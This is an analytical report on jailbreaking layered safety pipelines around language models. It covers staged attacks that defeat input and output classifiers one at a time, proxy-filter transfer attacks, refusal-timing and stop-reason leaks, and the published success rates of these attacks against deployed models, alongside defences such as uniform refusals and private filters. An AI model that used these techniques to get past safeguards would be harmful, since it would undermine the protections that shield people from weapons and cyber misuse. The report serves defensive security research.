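If pieces pass again half the time, the attacker needs 100 + 200 + 400 = 700 attempts, which is still very few. If they pass again one time in ten, the attacker needs 11,100. A defender could gain a lot by making success harder to repeat, even if every refusal shows which stage produced it.

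McKenzie and colleagues relied on an even stronger kind of reuse, because they looked for universal pieces. If an attacker needs answers to 20 questions, 300 tries are enough for all of them with universal pieces. Searching again for each question would take 6,000 tries and 300 accounts in total.

The weakest premise is that separate pieces will work together. The dials on Simon's safe are independent of one another. Simon calls a system "nearly decomposable" if its parts affect each other only weakly, like rooms with well-insulated walls. A safeguard pipeline is less decomposable than that, because the attacker has to put everything into one piece of text. The input classifier reads the parts meant for later stages, and the parts meant for the filters may distract the model. McKenzie and colleagues mention an earlier attack that could get past an output classifier but that an input classifier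 could easily have stopped, because the request looked suspicious.

If only a share $c$ of combinations works, the staged search takes about $300/c$ tries. That is 3,000 if one combination in ten works and 30,000 if one in a hundred does. The staged search would take as many tries as the blind one only if interference ruined all but 3 combinations in 10,000. These figures are probably too high, since they assume that the attacker starts over after each failure, when replacing one piece might be enough. McKenzie and colleagues saw interference in their own attack, but not nearly enough to defeat it.

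### Independence

The blind search takes a million tries only if the stages fail independently. If they tend to miss the same things, so that one candidate in 1,000 passes all three, the blind search takes 1,000 tries and 50 accounts, compared with at most 300 tries and 15 accounts for the staged search. Hiding which stage blocked a candidate still helps, but the attacker needs only about three times as many tries and accounts. With independent stages, the attacker would need more than 3,000 times as many.

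Real filters' failures can be so correlated that the developer gains nothing by hiding which filter blocked an attempt. Each of the language-model judges that Yang tested missed 10.5% of bad actions, and two together missed 5.2%. If an attacker's attempts resembled those test cases, a blind search against the pair would take about 19 tries. Beating the judges separately would take 9.5 tries each, which is also 19 in total. If the judges had failed independently, the blind search would have taken 91 tries. Against Yang's fixed-rule filter and judge, which did fail almost independently, it would have taken about 77.

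Buying filters from different companies does not reliably make them independent. Yang cites earlier measurements in which two models from different vendors, when both were wrong, gave the same wrong answer most of the time. The problem may be getting worse. In discussing AI systems that write, defend and test software, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research that found errors become more correlated as models become more capable. If one kind of model does all three jobs, its blind spots produce flaws that no stage is well placed to find.

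Long before language models, engineers tried to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program separately, on the assumption that their mistakes would differ. Yang credits Knight and Leveson with showing that this assumption fails. Two filters fine-tuned from one base model may be even more likely to share mistakes than separate teams of people, because the filters start with the same weights.

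### What a fourth layer adds

A developer with a three-stage pipeline might add a fourth stage that, like the others, lets through one candidate attack in 100. How much the new stage helps depends almost entirely on what kind of access the attacker has.

| Attacker's access | Tries against the product, three stages | Tries with a fourth | Extra accounts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inseparable | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 4,950,000 |
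| Semi-separable | 300 | 400 | 5 |
| Filters testable elsewhere, including the fourth | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Adding a fourth filter multiplies the number of attempts an attacker needs by 100 under inseparable access, but increases it by only a third under semi-separable access. If that filter is a public guard model, the attacker runs the extra 100 tests on their own computer and the developer sees no additional attempts.

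A filter that wrongly refuses 1% of harmless requests inconveniences honest users equally in every row, whatever the attacker can see. A fourth filter could therefore be well worth adding for one developer but not for another with identical filters and a more informative API.

Suppose the developer's budget covers either the fourth filter or a tenfold improvement to one of the first three, making that filter let through only one candidate in 1,000. Under inseparable access the fourth filter is better, because an attacker then needs 100 million tries, compared with 10 million after the improvement. Under semi-separable access the improvement is better, because it raises the number of tries to 1,200, compared with 400 with the fourth filter. The semi-separable total is a sum, so it depends mostly on the hardest stage, whereas the inseparable total is a product, so a tenfold improvement to any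 layer raises it tenfold.

For the same reason, spreading strength evenly across the stages is the worst arrangement against an attacker who can see them. A blind search takes a million tries against three filters that each pass one candidate in 100. It takes the same number against a pipeline with one filter that passes one in 10,000 and two that each pass one in 10. A staged search takes 300 tries against the even pipeline and 10,020 against the uneven one.

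Layers that fail independently also add more protection when the stages are hidden. Dung and Mai recommend that researchers often prefer a safety technique whose failures differ from those of existing techniques, even if it fails more frequently. This is good advice when an attempt has to defeat every layer at once. An attacker who can defeat the layers separately has to get past each one only once, so a weak but unusual layer adds little. For example, a filter that stops half of all candidates, independently of the other layers, doubles the blind search to two million tries but adds only two tries to the staged search.

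Independent layers can also refuse more harmless requests from honest users. The seven safeguards that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested separately refused 60% of harmless prompts between them, compared with 81% if their mistakes had been independent and 39% if they had overlapped completely. A layer that differs from the others adds more to this total because it refuses harmless requests that the others would have allowed. In the full stack, interactions cancelled out the reduction in refusals from overlap. With a more strongly safety-trained model in place of Vicuna, the stack stopped every attack but also refused every harmless prompt.

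### Attackers who adapt

Real attackers choose candidates based on which tricks have worked on other systems and what they learned from each failure, rather than drawing them at random. Simon conceded in a footnote that the safe example may exaggerate the savings because it treats every arrangement as equally likely. A burglar who guesses that the owner used a birthday would need far fewer than fifty billion billion attempts.

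Skill reduces the blind search far more than the staged one. If an expert's candidates get past each stage one time in five, the blind search takes 125 tries and the staged one 15. Hiding the stages now multiplies the number of tries by about 8, down from 3,333. If the developer closes accounts after 20 flagged queries, the expert needs 7 accounts instead of 1. A developer who tests each filter on a fixed list of old attacks can easily mistake the 8-fold increase for the 3,333-fold one and expect far too much from secrecy.

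Research on image classifiers had already found that a stack of weak defences can look much stronger than it is. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) studied adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person barely notices but a classifier mislabels them. They distinguished a static attacker, who does not know about the defences, from an adaptive one, who designs the attack around them. They combined three detectors of altered images and rejected any image that at least one flagged, much as a safeguard pipeline rejects a request that any stage flags.

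He et al. measured how much an attacker had to distort an image, with larger numbers meaning more visible changes. The average rose from 0.11 without detectors to 0.18 with all three, which was still imperceptible. Defences designed to complement each other did little better. One of them checked whether the classifier changed its answer when the image lost colour detail or became smoother. Compared with beating the colour check alone, beating both checks took 23% more distortion on handwritten digits and less distortion on small colour photographs.

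Part of the explanation was that the detectors often failed on the same images. He et al. made images to fool one detector and tested them on the other two. The success rate ranged from 18% to 96%, depending on the pair and the direction. Images made for either of two detectors fooled the third more than 90% of the time, but images made for that third detector fooled the others only about 20% of the time. An attacker who beats the strongest layer may therefore beat some of the others with little extra effort, in which case even the staged sum would be too high.

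These attackers also had the weights of every component, so they did not have to work through the detectors in order. They searched for one image that fooled the classifier and all the detectors together, using the exact scores to see whether each change helped. McKenzie et al. describe DualBreach, an attack on language models that similarly targets an input classifier and the model at once, using a stand-in for the classifier. Scores let an attacker avoid the product without learning which stage refused, because they show which attempts came close. But He et al. measured distortion rather than the number of queries, so their results are little help in estimating how many accounts an attacker would need.

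*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published language-model defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. In their original evaluations, most had attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For example, fixed test attacks had beaten two defences based on careful instructions to the model as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search beat both more than 95% of the time. If each of three independent stages let through 95% of an attacker's candidates, the first attempt would succeed 86% of the time, and hiding the stages would add little protection.

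Four of the defences were filters placed around a model. An automated search succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth. Nasr and colleagues conclude that stacking more detectors does not solve the underlying problem, although detectors still stop unsophisticated attacks. But their search had access to each detector's decision and confidence score, which is more than a semi-separable attacker gets. The results are therefore strong evidence that filters are weak when attackers can see how they respond, but much weaker evidence about a pipeline that hides its stages.

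Two other results from the same study, though, suggest that secrecy has limits. One defence against prompt injection depended on a hidden test that the attacker was not supposed to know about. The search beat it 95% of the time with full knowledge of how it worked, and still 76% of the time without being designed around the test. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition in which more than 500 participants together beat every defence, even with limited information and feedback. This does not show how often one person would succeed, but it does resemble the conditions a public chatbot faces, where many people try and only one has to publish what worked.

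How much an attacker gains from knowing which stage refused a request therefore depends heavily on the attacker. Accurate feedback cannot make the best available attack harder, because the attacker can always ignore it. The only exception would be feedback that the developer had made misleading.

Feedback can be even more valuable to an attacker who adapts, because adapting requires learning from earlier attempts. If every attempt ends in the same refusal, the attacker cannot tell a change that got past the input classifier from one that achieved nothing. This stalled McKenzie and colleagues' automated search against Claude Opus 4, and in their plain-language summary they call knowledge of the blocking layer "critical" to their attack's success. An expert can sometimes infer from experience which layer blocked an attempt, but an automated search that starts with poor candidates has to get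 that information from the pipeline.

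## What the experiments show

If stage feedback helps attackers as much as the arithmetic suggests, attacks should succeed far less often when a pipeline hides it. McKenzie and colleagues came closest to testing this. Against one pipeline, their attack with stage feedback succeeded on 71% of a set of weapons requests, and an attack prepared elsewhere, nominally without stage feedback, succeeded on 33%. The two attacks differed in too many other ways for the difference to show how much the feedback helped.

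### The pipelines under test

The researchers built six pipelines around Qwen3-14B, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. In each pipeline, a single filter model checked both requests and answers. Four of the filters were published guard models: Llama Guard 3, Llama Guard 4, ShieldGemma and WildGuard. The other two were ordinary chat models, Gemma 2 and Qwen3, which the researchers turned into classifiers by few-shot prompting. They gave each model instructions and a few worked examples, asked whether a text was harmful, and used the probability it assigned to "yes" as the score.

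To set the thresholds, the researchers ran 4,000 harmless requests through each pipeline and looked for pairs of thresholds that kept total refusals at or below 15%. From those, they picked the pair that made the two filters refuse about equally often. The Gemma 2 pipeline's thresholds were about 0.047 for requests and 0.011 for answers, so it blocked any answer that the filter rated at least 1.1% likely to be harmful.

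The attacks had to obtain answers to two sets of harmful requests. StrongREJECT has 313, on subjects from illegal goods to disinformation. ClearHarm's weapons requests are designed so that any answer that complies gives seriously harmful information. The automated judge's strict standard generally gave lower success rates than the scoring in several earlier papers. However, the judge did not check whether answers were correct, so a confident, detailed and wrong answer about a weapon would count as a success.

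### Conventional attacks

The table gives the share of ClearHarm requests for which each conventional attack obtained a harmful answer.

| Filter | Persuasive rephrasing | Disguise as another task | Random variations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% | 62% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 84% | 28% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 77% | 42% | 3% |
| WildGuard | 64% | 100% | 4% |
| ShieldGemma | 13% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3, few-shot | 1% | 9% | 0% |
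| Gemma 2, few-shot | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A filter can do well against one attack and fail against another. WildGuard stopped nearly all the random variations but none of the disguised requests. The best filter was Gemma 2 9B with only instructions and examples, and no special training. It did better than ShieldGemma, which Google made by fine-tuning the same base model.

The zeros in the last row apply only to ClearHarm. On StrongREJECT, persuasive rephrasing still got past the Gemma 2 pipeline for 12% of requests. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that many of those requests have legitimate uses, so a persuasively rephrased request and its answer can both look harmless.

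None of these attacks used stage feedback, so their zero scores also apply under inseparable access. But they are weak evidence that hiding the stages helps, because the attacks didn't adapt to the filters and would have scored zero even if the attacker had seen every stage's decision.

### The staged attack and the proxy attack

The staged attack assumed semi-separable black-box access to the Gemma 2 pipeline. The researchers ran automated searches for text that got past each filter, guided only by whether the filter accepted or rejected each attempt. They used requests from outside ClearHarm for these searches, so the 71% comes from questions that were not used in the search.

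The researchers ran 20 searches against the input classifier and kept three results. They then ran 60 searches against the output classifier, kept four complete combinations and tested each on ClearHarm with up to 40 rephrasings per request. The best combination had a 71% success rate. The searches took 507 hours on Nvidia H100 graphics processors, excluding what they call the "considerable cost" of trying different settings beforehand.

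The attack also worked on StrongREJECT and with three other models behind the filters: Qwen3-32B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. It worked slightly better on the Qwen models, but even the worst result was above 30%. The weakness is therefore not specific to Qwen3-14B.

For the other attack, the researchers prepared the text on a proxy pipeline and used it on the target. The proxy's filters ran on Qwen3 instead of Gemma 2 and had much simpler instructions, without examples. Preparation took 15 GPU-hours, again excluding exploratory runs. The attack succeeded on 33% of ClearHarm requests, also with up to 40 rephrasings per request.

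Both percentages depend heavily on the number of tries, which was 40. If every try had the same chance of success, 71% would correspond to about 3% per try and 33% to about 1%.

The paper's discussion section says that the stronger attack used "separable component access", but the method section describes semi-separable access. The design matches the method section, because the researchers could reach the output classifier only through the model. Anyone who reads only the discussion might conclude that the 71% result requires an attacker who can run each filter separately, when it required much less access.

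### What the gap between 71% and 33% proves

| | Staged attack | Proxy attack |
|---|---|---|
| Stated access to the target | Semi-separable, black-box | Inseparable, black-box |
| System used for the search | The target itself | A proxy with different filters |
| Feedback during the search | Accept or reject | Numerical scores |
| Route to the output classifier | Through the model | Direct |
| Compute | 507 GPU-hours | 15 GPU-hours |
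| Final selection | Best of four combinations on the whole target | Pieces checked against individual target components |
| Success on ClearHarm | 71% | 33% |

Some of these differences helped the staged attack. It used about 34 times as much compute, and the researchers fitted it to the filters it had to beat. Others helped the proxy attack, which had exact scores and could test text on its output classifier without first getting a model to write it. Two results are not enough to tell how much each difference contributed, so the 38-point gap cannot be attributed to stage feedback.

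The proxy attack also used more access than it was stated to have. The searches ran without access to the target pipeline, but the researchers chose the best pieces by testing them on individual components of the target. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes the result as initial evidence that attacks are feasible "with no access to the target pipeline".

McKenzie and colleagues point out that an attacker could instead test pairs of pieces on the whole pipeline, which would take more queries. Ten searches for each filter give 100 possible pairs, and trying each pair on ten requests would take 1,000 queries, most of them probably refused. If the developer closed accounts after 20 flagged queries, as in the earlier examples, this could use up nearly 50 accounts. A sensible attacker would drop bad pairs early and need fewer. Even so, McKenzie and colleagues argue that a proxy attack is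 hard to notice because it sends the target only 40 queries per request, and that figure doesn't include the queries used to choose the pieces.

The 33% figure could therefore be too high for a strictly inseparable attacker, who might choose worse pieces. It could also be too low, because 15 GPU-hours is a small budget and a better proxy might have helped.

Reporting the best of four combinations is less of a problem, because a real attacker would also keep whichever worked best. That makes 71% a reasonable estimate of what someone willing to run all the searches could achieve. A single search would be expected to do worse, since the researchers found that the combinations varied in effectiveness even when each piece worked well by itself.

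No run withheld stage feedback while keeping everything else the same. The researchers could have run the same search with the same target and number of queries, but reported only whether the whole request had succeeded. Results vary between searches, so a fair comparison would need several under each condition. At about $1,000 for a complete set of searches, five sets with stage feedback and five without would cost about $10,000 in computing, which a research group could afford.

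There are reasons to expect the blind search to do badly, but it might only have been slow. Conventional attacks never succeeded on ClearHarm against this pipeline, and a search that produces only failures gives an attacker nothing to learn from, as the team found with Claude Opus 4. However, the black-box searches against the Gemma 2 pipeline used StrongREJECT requests, where persuasive rephrasing sometimes succeeded. A blind search would have had those few successes to build on, so hiding the stage might only have delayed the attack.

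The experiment shows that a pipeline can stop every conventional attack and still fail against an attacker who works through it in stages. It also gives developers good reason not to rely only on hiding the stages, since an attack developed against different filters succeeded on a third of the ClearHarm queries. The experiment did not measure how much hiding the stages would have helped against the staged attack.

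### Conditions that favour one side

The defender benefited from both the generous over-refusal rate and attacks that could still be improved. The researchers optimised each piece of an attack separately, and they expect that a search that accounted for interference between the pieces could do better.

Other conditions favour the attacker. The filters had between 7 and 12 billion parameters, which is small compared with what a large developer can afford to run, and the researchers say that open-weight filters generally need improvement. The filters read complete answers, whereas a streaming filter would probably have stopped the proxy attack. The researchers were also attacking their own system, so they did not risk suspension.

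ClearHarm also contains only English-language questions about weapons, so the results may not apply to other languages, cyberattacks or conversations in which a harmful purpose emerges gradually.

The researchers partly answered the objection about small filters by applying the same general approach to deployed products. On Claude Opus 4, they obtained harmful answers to 79% of 100 requests about biological weapons, and to all 100 when they also allowed rewording. They also got past GPT-5's safeguards but report no success rate. A slower OpenAI check flagged the conversation after the answer had arrived and tightened the filtering of later requests. The harm therefore depended on whether an attacker could start new conversations that OpenAI would not connect to the old one. The researchers found that this was possible. Both companies accepted that the answers were harmful and fixed some of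 the weaknesses.

These tests show that attacking a pipeline part by part can work on much stronger systems than the one in the main experiment. However, they did not repeat that experiment's method, since the work on Opus 4 relied partly on manual testing and on an API feature that the main experiment had excluded. Both products revealed which stage had refused, so these tests, like the main experiment, had no hidden-stage version for comparison.

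### The AI Security Leaderboard

FAR.AI, where most of STACK's authors work, has since tested commercial models on a much larger scale. In June and July 2026, it tested models from four companies through their public APIs. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimates what it would cost an attacker to find a universal jailbreak for each model.

*Separable, semi-separable and inseparable access* combines 67 known techniques, mostly from public sources, into 1,500 candidate attacks. A program assembled 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced tester chose the other 500. The harmful requests covered five domains (chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber threats), with 72 requests in each. Half were technically specific, and half stated a harmful purpose more openly.

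Candidates went through three rounds because testing every candidate on every request would have cost too much. A candidate first had to succeed on at least half of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 different ones. Those that passed both rounds were tested on all 72 requests and counted as universal if they succeeded on at least 75%.

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random candidates | Universal, of 500 expert candidates | Estimated cost of finding one |
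|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000 |

More than three-quarters of the expert's candidates were universal against Grok 4.5 in at least one domain. The expert had not tailored them to any model, so an attacker who targeted one model might do better. However, the cost estimates include no universal jailbreak for biological weapons against either of the weaker models.

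The counts of successful jailbreaks are probably too low. Team members labelled 600 responses and found that the automated scoring had missed about 24% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly counted about 2% of the failed attempts as jailbreaks.

### How to read the dollar figures

The $58 and $278 figures are averages, the cost of the random tests divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and minor variations on one idea are less useful than different ideas. Timm and colleagues therefore also calculated the expected cost for an attacker who screens candidates cheaply, confirms the promising ones and stops at the first success, and they corrected this estimate for near-duplicates.

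Cost estimates for individual domains depend heavily on the method. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain at $24. The more detailed method puts it at $206, which makes cyber the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok failed. The ranking of the models is more reliable than the cost estimates, because it stayed the same under every setting the researchers tried.

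The $14,000 figure for the two strongest models is a statistical lower bound. If none of 1,000 random candidates works, then with 95% confidence fewer than about three in 1,000 candidates of that kind would work, and the researchers convert such a limit into a cost. If they had tested twice as many candidates and still found no successes, the bound would have roughly doubled for the same models. The figure therefore depends partly on how much testing FAR.AI paid for, and Fable 5 and Sol may not be equally strong even though they share it.

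It also applies only to attackers who have FAR.AI's tools and use the same collection of techniques. The announcement calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

### Stage disclosure on the leaderboard

Timm and colleagues scored the final text for compliance, relevance and harmful content. They did not report which stage stopped an attack, or vary whether the attacker could find out. They also excluded any method that changes an attack in response to the target's behaviour, including the kind of search behind the 71% result. Running such searches across so many attacks and requests would have taken too many resources. Their attacker could send a scripted follow-up message but could not use a refusal to decide what to try next.

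The leaderboard therefore tests what attackers can do without stage feedback. One in 16 random candidates was universal in some domain against Grok 4.5, and one in 56 was against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Hiding which stage refused would not have changed these results, because the attacks never used that information. Both companies would gain more from better safeguards than from uniform refusals.

Fable 5 had one of the two best results even though Anthropic's API gives customers a good deal of information about each block. This fits the earlier point that feedback cannot weaken a pipeline against attackers who ignore it, but it does not show that the feedback is harmless. The Gemma 2 pipeline also had a perfect score against fixed attacks on weapons requests, but not against an attack that adapted.

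Cisco tested 15 closed models with single prompts and with conversations in which the attacker adapted to the replies, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). The attack success rate in conversations was nearly 25% against GPT-5.4, up from the low single digits for single prompts, and 73% against Gemini 3 Pro, up from about 18%. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite showed the opposite pattern, with a relatively high rate for single prompts but the lowest rate of all the models, about 8%, for conversations. Good scores against fixed attacks, and rankings based on them, may therefore not hold when attackers adapt. But Cisco's comparison changed the whole style of attack, so it also cannot isolate the value of knowing which stage refused.

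### UK AISI's tests and newer results

The UK's AI Security Institute measures how long its own experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Davies, a co-author of STACK, reports in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about this work, that they found one for every system they tested. Finding a jailbreak for biological misuse took five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content, and the time needed for some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance, so more capable models were not reliably harder to break.

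The talk refers to work on GPT-5 as recent, so these figures probably predate the models on the leaderboard. Expert time is a more realistic measure than the effort a random search takes, because experts learn from each failure and use the product's feedback. This also means that expert time depends on both the strength of the filters and the value of the feedback, so a rise from ten minutes to seven hours could come from better filters, less informative refusals or both. Davies credits deliberate engineering work on safeguards.

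AISI has continued to test newer systems. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported in October 2026 that AISI's evaluations included Google's Gemini 4 Argon and would test safeguards, but the minister gave no results. In December, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network in every completed run. The testers had disabled the models' safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), so the result shows what the models can do once an attacker has got past the pipeline, but not how hard it is to get past.

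The security company Gray Swan has newer safeguard results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In entries from November 2026, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons has a 1.4% chance of succeeding against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance against Gemini 4 Neon. At a 1.4% success rate, at least one of 40 independent attempts would succeed about 43% of the time. The per-attempt rates are not comparable with the leaderboard's results, which count attacks that work across most of a domain.

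The data analysis company Artificial Analysis has begun to look at where refusals come from. *Toward a safer future* (December 2026), the launch article for its safety index, has a section on API refusals and model refusals. This distinction separates blocks around the model from refusals by the model itself, but it doesn't separate input classifier blocks from output classifier blocks. Recording it for every failed attack would show testers whether the model or a safeguard around it stopped the attack. Measuring how much this information helps an attacker would still require withholding it in some of the attacks.

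## What defenders can do and what it costs

Developers have to decide how much to hide before anyone has run that experiment. McKenzie and colleagues advise them to make refusals look alike, to run every stage even after an early one blocks the request, and to keep their filters private. Anthropic has focused most of its published work on a classifier that reads the request and the answer together, and UK AISI recommends looking for patterns across many queries.

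### Refusals that look the same

McKenzie and colleagues suggest having the model write the refusal when a classifier blocks a request. Someone who asks in Spanish about a neighbour's lock then gets a refusal in Spanish about locks, whichever stage blocked the request. A developer could instead replace the model's own refusals with the filters' fixed sentence, but honest users would lose the explanation or safer suggestion that a model's refusal often contains.

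The pipeline would add very little computation. At the 0.05% refusal rate Anthropic measured for one of its models, it would write about one extra refusal per 2,000 requests.

Making the imitation convincing is harder, because a model told to refuse may write shorter or blunter refusals than one that decides to refuse by itself. An attacker who collected enough of both could learn to tell them apart. A developer can check for this by training a classifier to distinguish the two kinds of refusal and seeing whether it does better than chance. The model writing the refusal also reads the attacker's text, so its output should go through the output classifier like any other answer.

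Everything else in the response has to match too, including error codes, stop reasons and token counts. The shared stop reason in Anthropic's billing guide for Fable 5 only partly hid the source of a refusal, because a category field still identified the classifier. A developer could keep the category without revealing which stage refused if a single component assigned it to every refusal based only on the request, which the attacker already knows.

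If every block produced the same message, honest users would lose some of the information they need to fix or appeal a block. OpenAI asks people who dispute a block to send support the exact safety message, which would then be useless. In April 2026, a user whose profile on Microsoft's support forum lists Microsoft as their employer reported that a GPT-5.4 deployment was answering "hi" with a stock refusal. The user could not tell whether a content filter was the cause (He, 2026).

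Private records solve part of this problem. OpenAI also asks for the request ID, and the moderator's reply to He began by explaining how to find one. If the developer logs which stage blocked the request under that ID, support staff can look it up to help the customer, and the API doesn't have to disclose it to everyone. An attacker could also file support tickets, but the answers would come far too slowly for an automated search.

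Software that switches to another model after a refusal needs a different solution. When Anthropic's API switches, it reveals that a classifier acted. To hide this, the API would also have to switch after the model's own refusals. This would send more requests to the second model, and some users would get an answer that the first model had refused to give.

Uniform refusals are therefore most useful on filters that customers cannot switch off, that guard against severe harm and that rarely stop honest users. They make less sense on an adjustable filter for swearing or violence, where customers need to see what went wrong and attackers gain little. Uniform refusals also tell users that the pipeline refused, which avoids the main objection to Fable 5's hidden safeguard. According to WinBuzzer (2026), researchers complained that answers weakened without notice could distort their evaluations.

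### Running every stage after an early block

Giving every refusal the same wording does little to hide which stage blocked a request if the input filter's refusals still arrive in a fraction of a second. McKenzie and colleagues recommend running every request through all the stages, even after an early one flags it, and then discarding the answer to any flagged request.

In ordinary use this is cheap. If the input classifier blocks a share $b$ of requests, the model normally answers the remaining $1-b$. Running it on everything increases generation by

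$$
\frac{b}{1-b}, \qquad \text{which for } b = 0.01 \text{ is } 1.01\%.
$$

This assumes the discarded answers are of average length. If they are five times as long, the increase is about 5%. At a block rate of 0.05%, the increase is negligible.

Attackers can make this defense much more expensive by sending requests they know will be blocked, because the developer now generates a full answer to each one. If these requests raise the blocked share to 20%, generation rises by 25%, and asking for very long answers raises it further. Rate limits cap the added cost. Charging for the discarded answers would make attackers pay, but it would also charge customers for text they never saw when the classifier blocked their harmless requests by mistake.

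An agent must not send email or run code while working on a request that the input classifier has blocked, so the pipeline has to disable or simulate its tools. If the simulated tools run faster than the real ones, they bring back a timing difference.

Running every stage still leaks information through response time, because a model takes longer to write an answer than to refuse. If an answer takes 12 seconds and a refusal takes 2, a refusal that arrives after 12 seconds shows that the model complied and a filter caused the refusal. The attacker can now learn this even about requests that the input classifier blocked, which previously would not have reached the model.

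A developer can remove the remaining signal by returning every refusal after the same delay. The table uses the earlier assumptions that there are three independent stages, that each stage lets through one candidate in 100, and that an attacker can reuse pieces once they work. All refusals have the same wording.

| When the pipeline returns a refusal | Average tries |
|---|---|
| As soon as a stage objects | 300 |
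| After every stage has run | 10,100 |
| After the same delay every time | 1,000,000 |

If every stage always runs, the attacker needs about 100 tries to find a request the model will answer, which they can recognise by the long wait. They can't tell which of the two filters blocked a request, so getting past both takes another 10,000 tries. Returning every response after the same delay also hides whether the model answered.

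The common delay also lets the pipeline wait instead of generating answers it will discard. But the delay has to be at least as long as the slowest block, or the late refusals will all come from the output classifier. Honest users who are refused would have to wait that long too, perhaps half a minute for a refusal the pipeline could have sent immediately. McKenzie and colleagues' version is quicker for most of them and adjusts automatically to server load, but it hides less.

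### Holding answers back

Neither approach works if the pipeline streams its answers, because an answer that stops midway reveals that the output classifier blocked it. To hide this, the pipeline has to hold back the whole answer until the classifier has checked it.

At 50 tokens a second (an invented but plausible speed), a 600-token answer takes 12 seconds to write. If the system withholds the answer until it is complete, the user sees nothing during that time instead of starting to read almost immediately. This delay is a serious drawback for a chat product, and Sharma and colleagues required their classifiers to support streaming.

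Defenders can compromise by showing the text with a lag. If the display stays 100 tokens behind the model, every user waits an extra 2 seconds, and a block within the first 100 tokens reveals no text. Later blocks still visibly cut off the answer, but the user sees 100 fewer tokens. The lag also gives some protection against implementation errors. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, one such error let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer, which at first made one report look like a universal jailbreak.

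According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, OpenAI may delay streaming for a user who appears to be violating its policies while it runs additional checks. If the answer fails them, the user sees none of it. This spares most customers the delay, but a delayed user can notice it and infer that OpenAI suspects them. OpenAI's cybersecurity documentation says that some other checks may still interrupt an answer with a policy error mid-stream.

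Developers can save some time by running stages in parallel. In *DoubtProbe* (2026), a proposed jailbreak defence, the model starts writing while the defence is still auditing the request. This avoids adding the full audit time to every answer, but it hides the audit stage only if the pipeline also controls when it releases a refusal.

### Keeping the filters private

Hiding the stages in the product does little good if attackers can test the same filters elsewhere. McKenzie and colleagues advise developers to control access to their filters tightly and not to release them, or close variants of them, as open weights or through a moderation service. They also recommend training filters on proprietary data or starting from a non-public base model, so that an attacker's stand-in resembles the real filters less.

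Keeping a filter private stops attackers from practising on it, but cannot stop attacks developed on other filters from transferring to it. The proxy attack that succeeded on 33% of requests had transferred from one base model to another. McKenzie and colleagues did not test a proxy more similar to the target, so nobody knows how much higher the success rate would have been. They say transfer is harder to prevent than attacks that work through the stages.

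Withdrawing public moderation services to protect a few frontier products would mainly hurt the other companies that use them. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends the company's free moderation service to developers who want to reduce unsafe content, and many small companies could not build anything as good. A developer can offer a public filter and keep a separate one for its own products, provided that the two don't share a base model or much training data, but it then has to pay to build and maintain both.

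Private filters are also harder for outsiders to evaluate. Researchers who can only reach a filter through the product cannot easily measure which languages or professions have their requests wrongly blocked. Giving selected testers access under contract helps, but the developer then chooses who tests its filter.

Sharma and colleagues published the rules that define what their classifiers should block and described how they generated the training data, but left out some details for security. An attacker could follow the published method with an open-weight model to build a rough stand-in for the classifiers. The stand-in would not start from Claude's weights, which probably matters more than the missing details because jailbreaks transfer better between models with similar internal representations.

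### From two filters to one

Anthropic's research has moved from separate filters towards joint judgement. *Constitutional Classifiers* starts with a "constitution", a list of permitted and prohibited content written in ordinary language. For example, the rules for chemical weapons allow explanations of high-school chemistry but prohibit help with purifying restricted chemicals. A model without safety training writes requests and answers covering each category. The researchers expand this set by translating and rephrasing the examples and adding known jailbreaks, then use it to fine-tune an input classifier and an output classifier. When a new threat appears, they can change the rules and generate new training data.

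The input classifier also protects the output classifier. It learns to block requests to set up a code, because a coded answer may look harmless to a filter that does not receive the request.

Anthropic invited 405 people to test the prototype in a bug-bounty programme, and 183 actively took part. They tried to get detailed answers to ten prohibited questions, for up to $15,000 per report. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on this (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions in even half the detail that an unguarded model gave. Participants knew the architecture and learned which of their submitted answers had met that standard, so in those respects the test was harder on the prototype than a real attack. However, the prototype refused 44% of ordinary traffic.

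The practical version added 23.7% to computing costs. It blocked over 95% of 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques left out of the training data, compared with 14% for the model alone. But Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bug-bounty programme for the first generation produced one universal jailbreak.

Further testing exposed a weakness in using separate input and output classifiers. Attackers could split a harmful request into pieces that the input classifier did not flag, and could also have the model disguise its answers. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which needed no special training because the existing input classifier worked well in the new role.

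Two of these attacks also lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions, from 74% to 49% and 32% respectively. A defence that forces attackers to use heavier disguises can therefore make the answers that get through less useful.

### Cascades and probes

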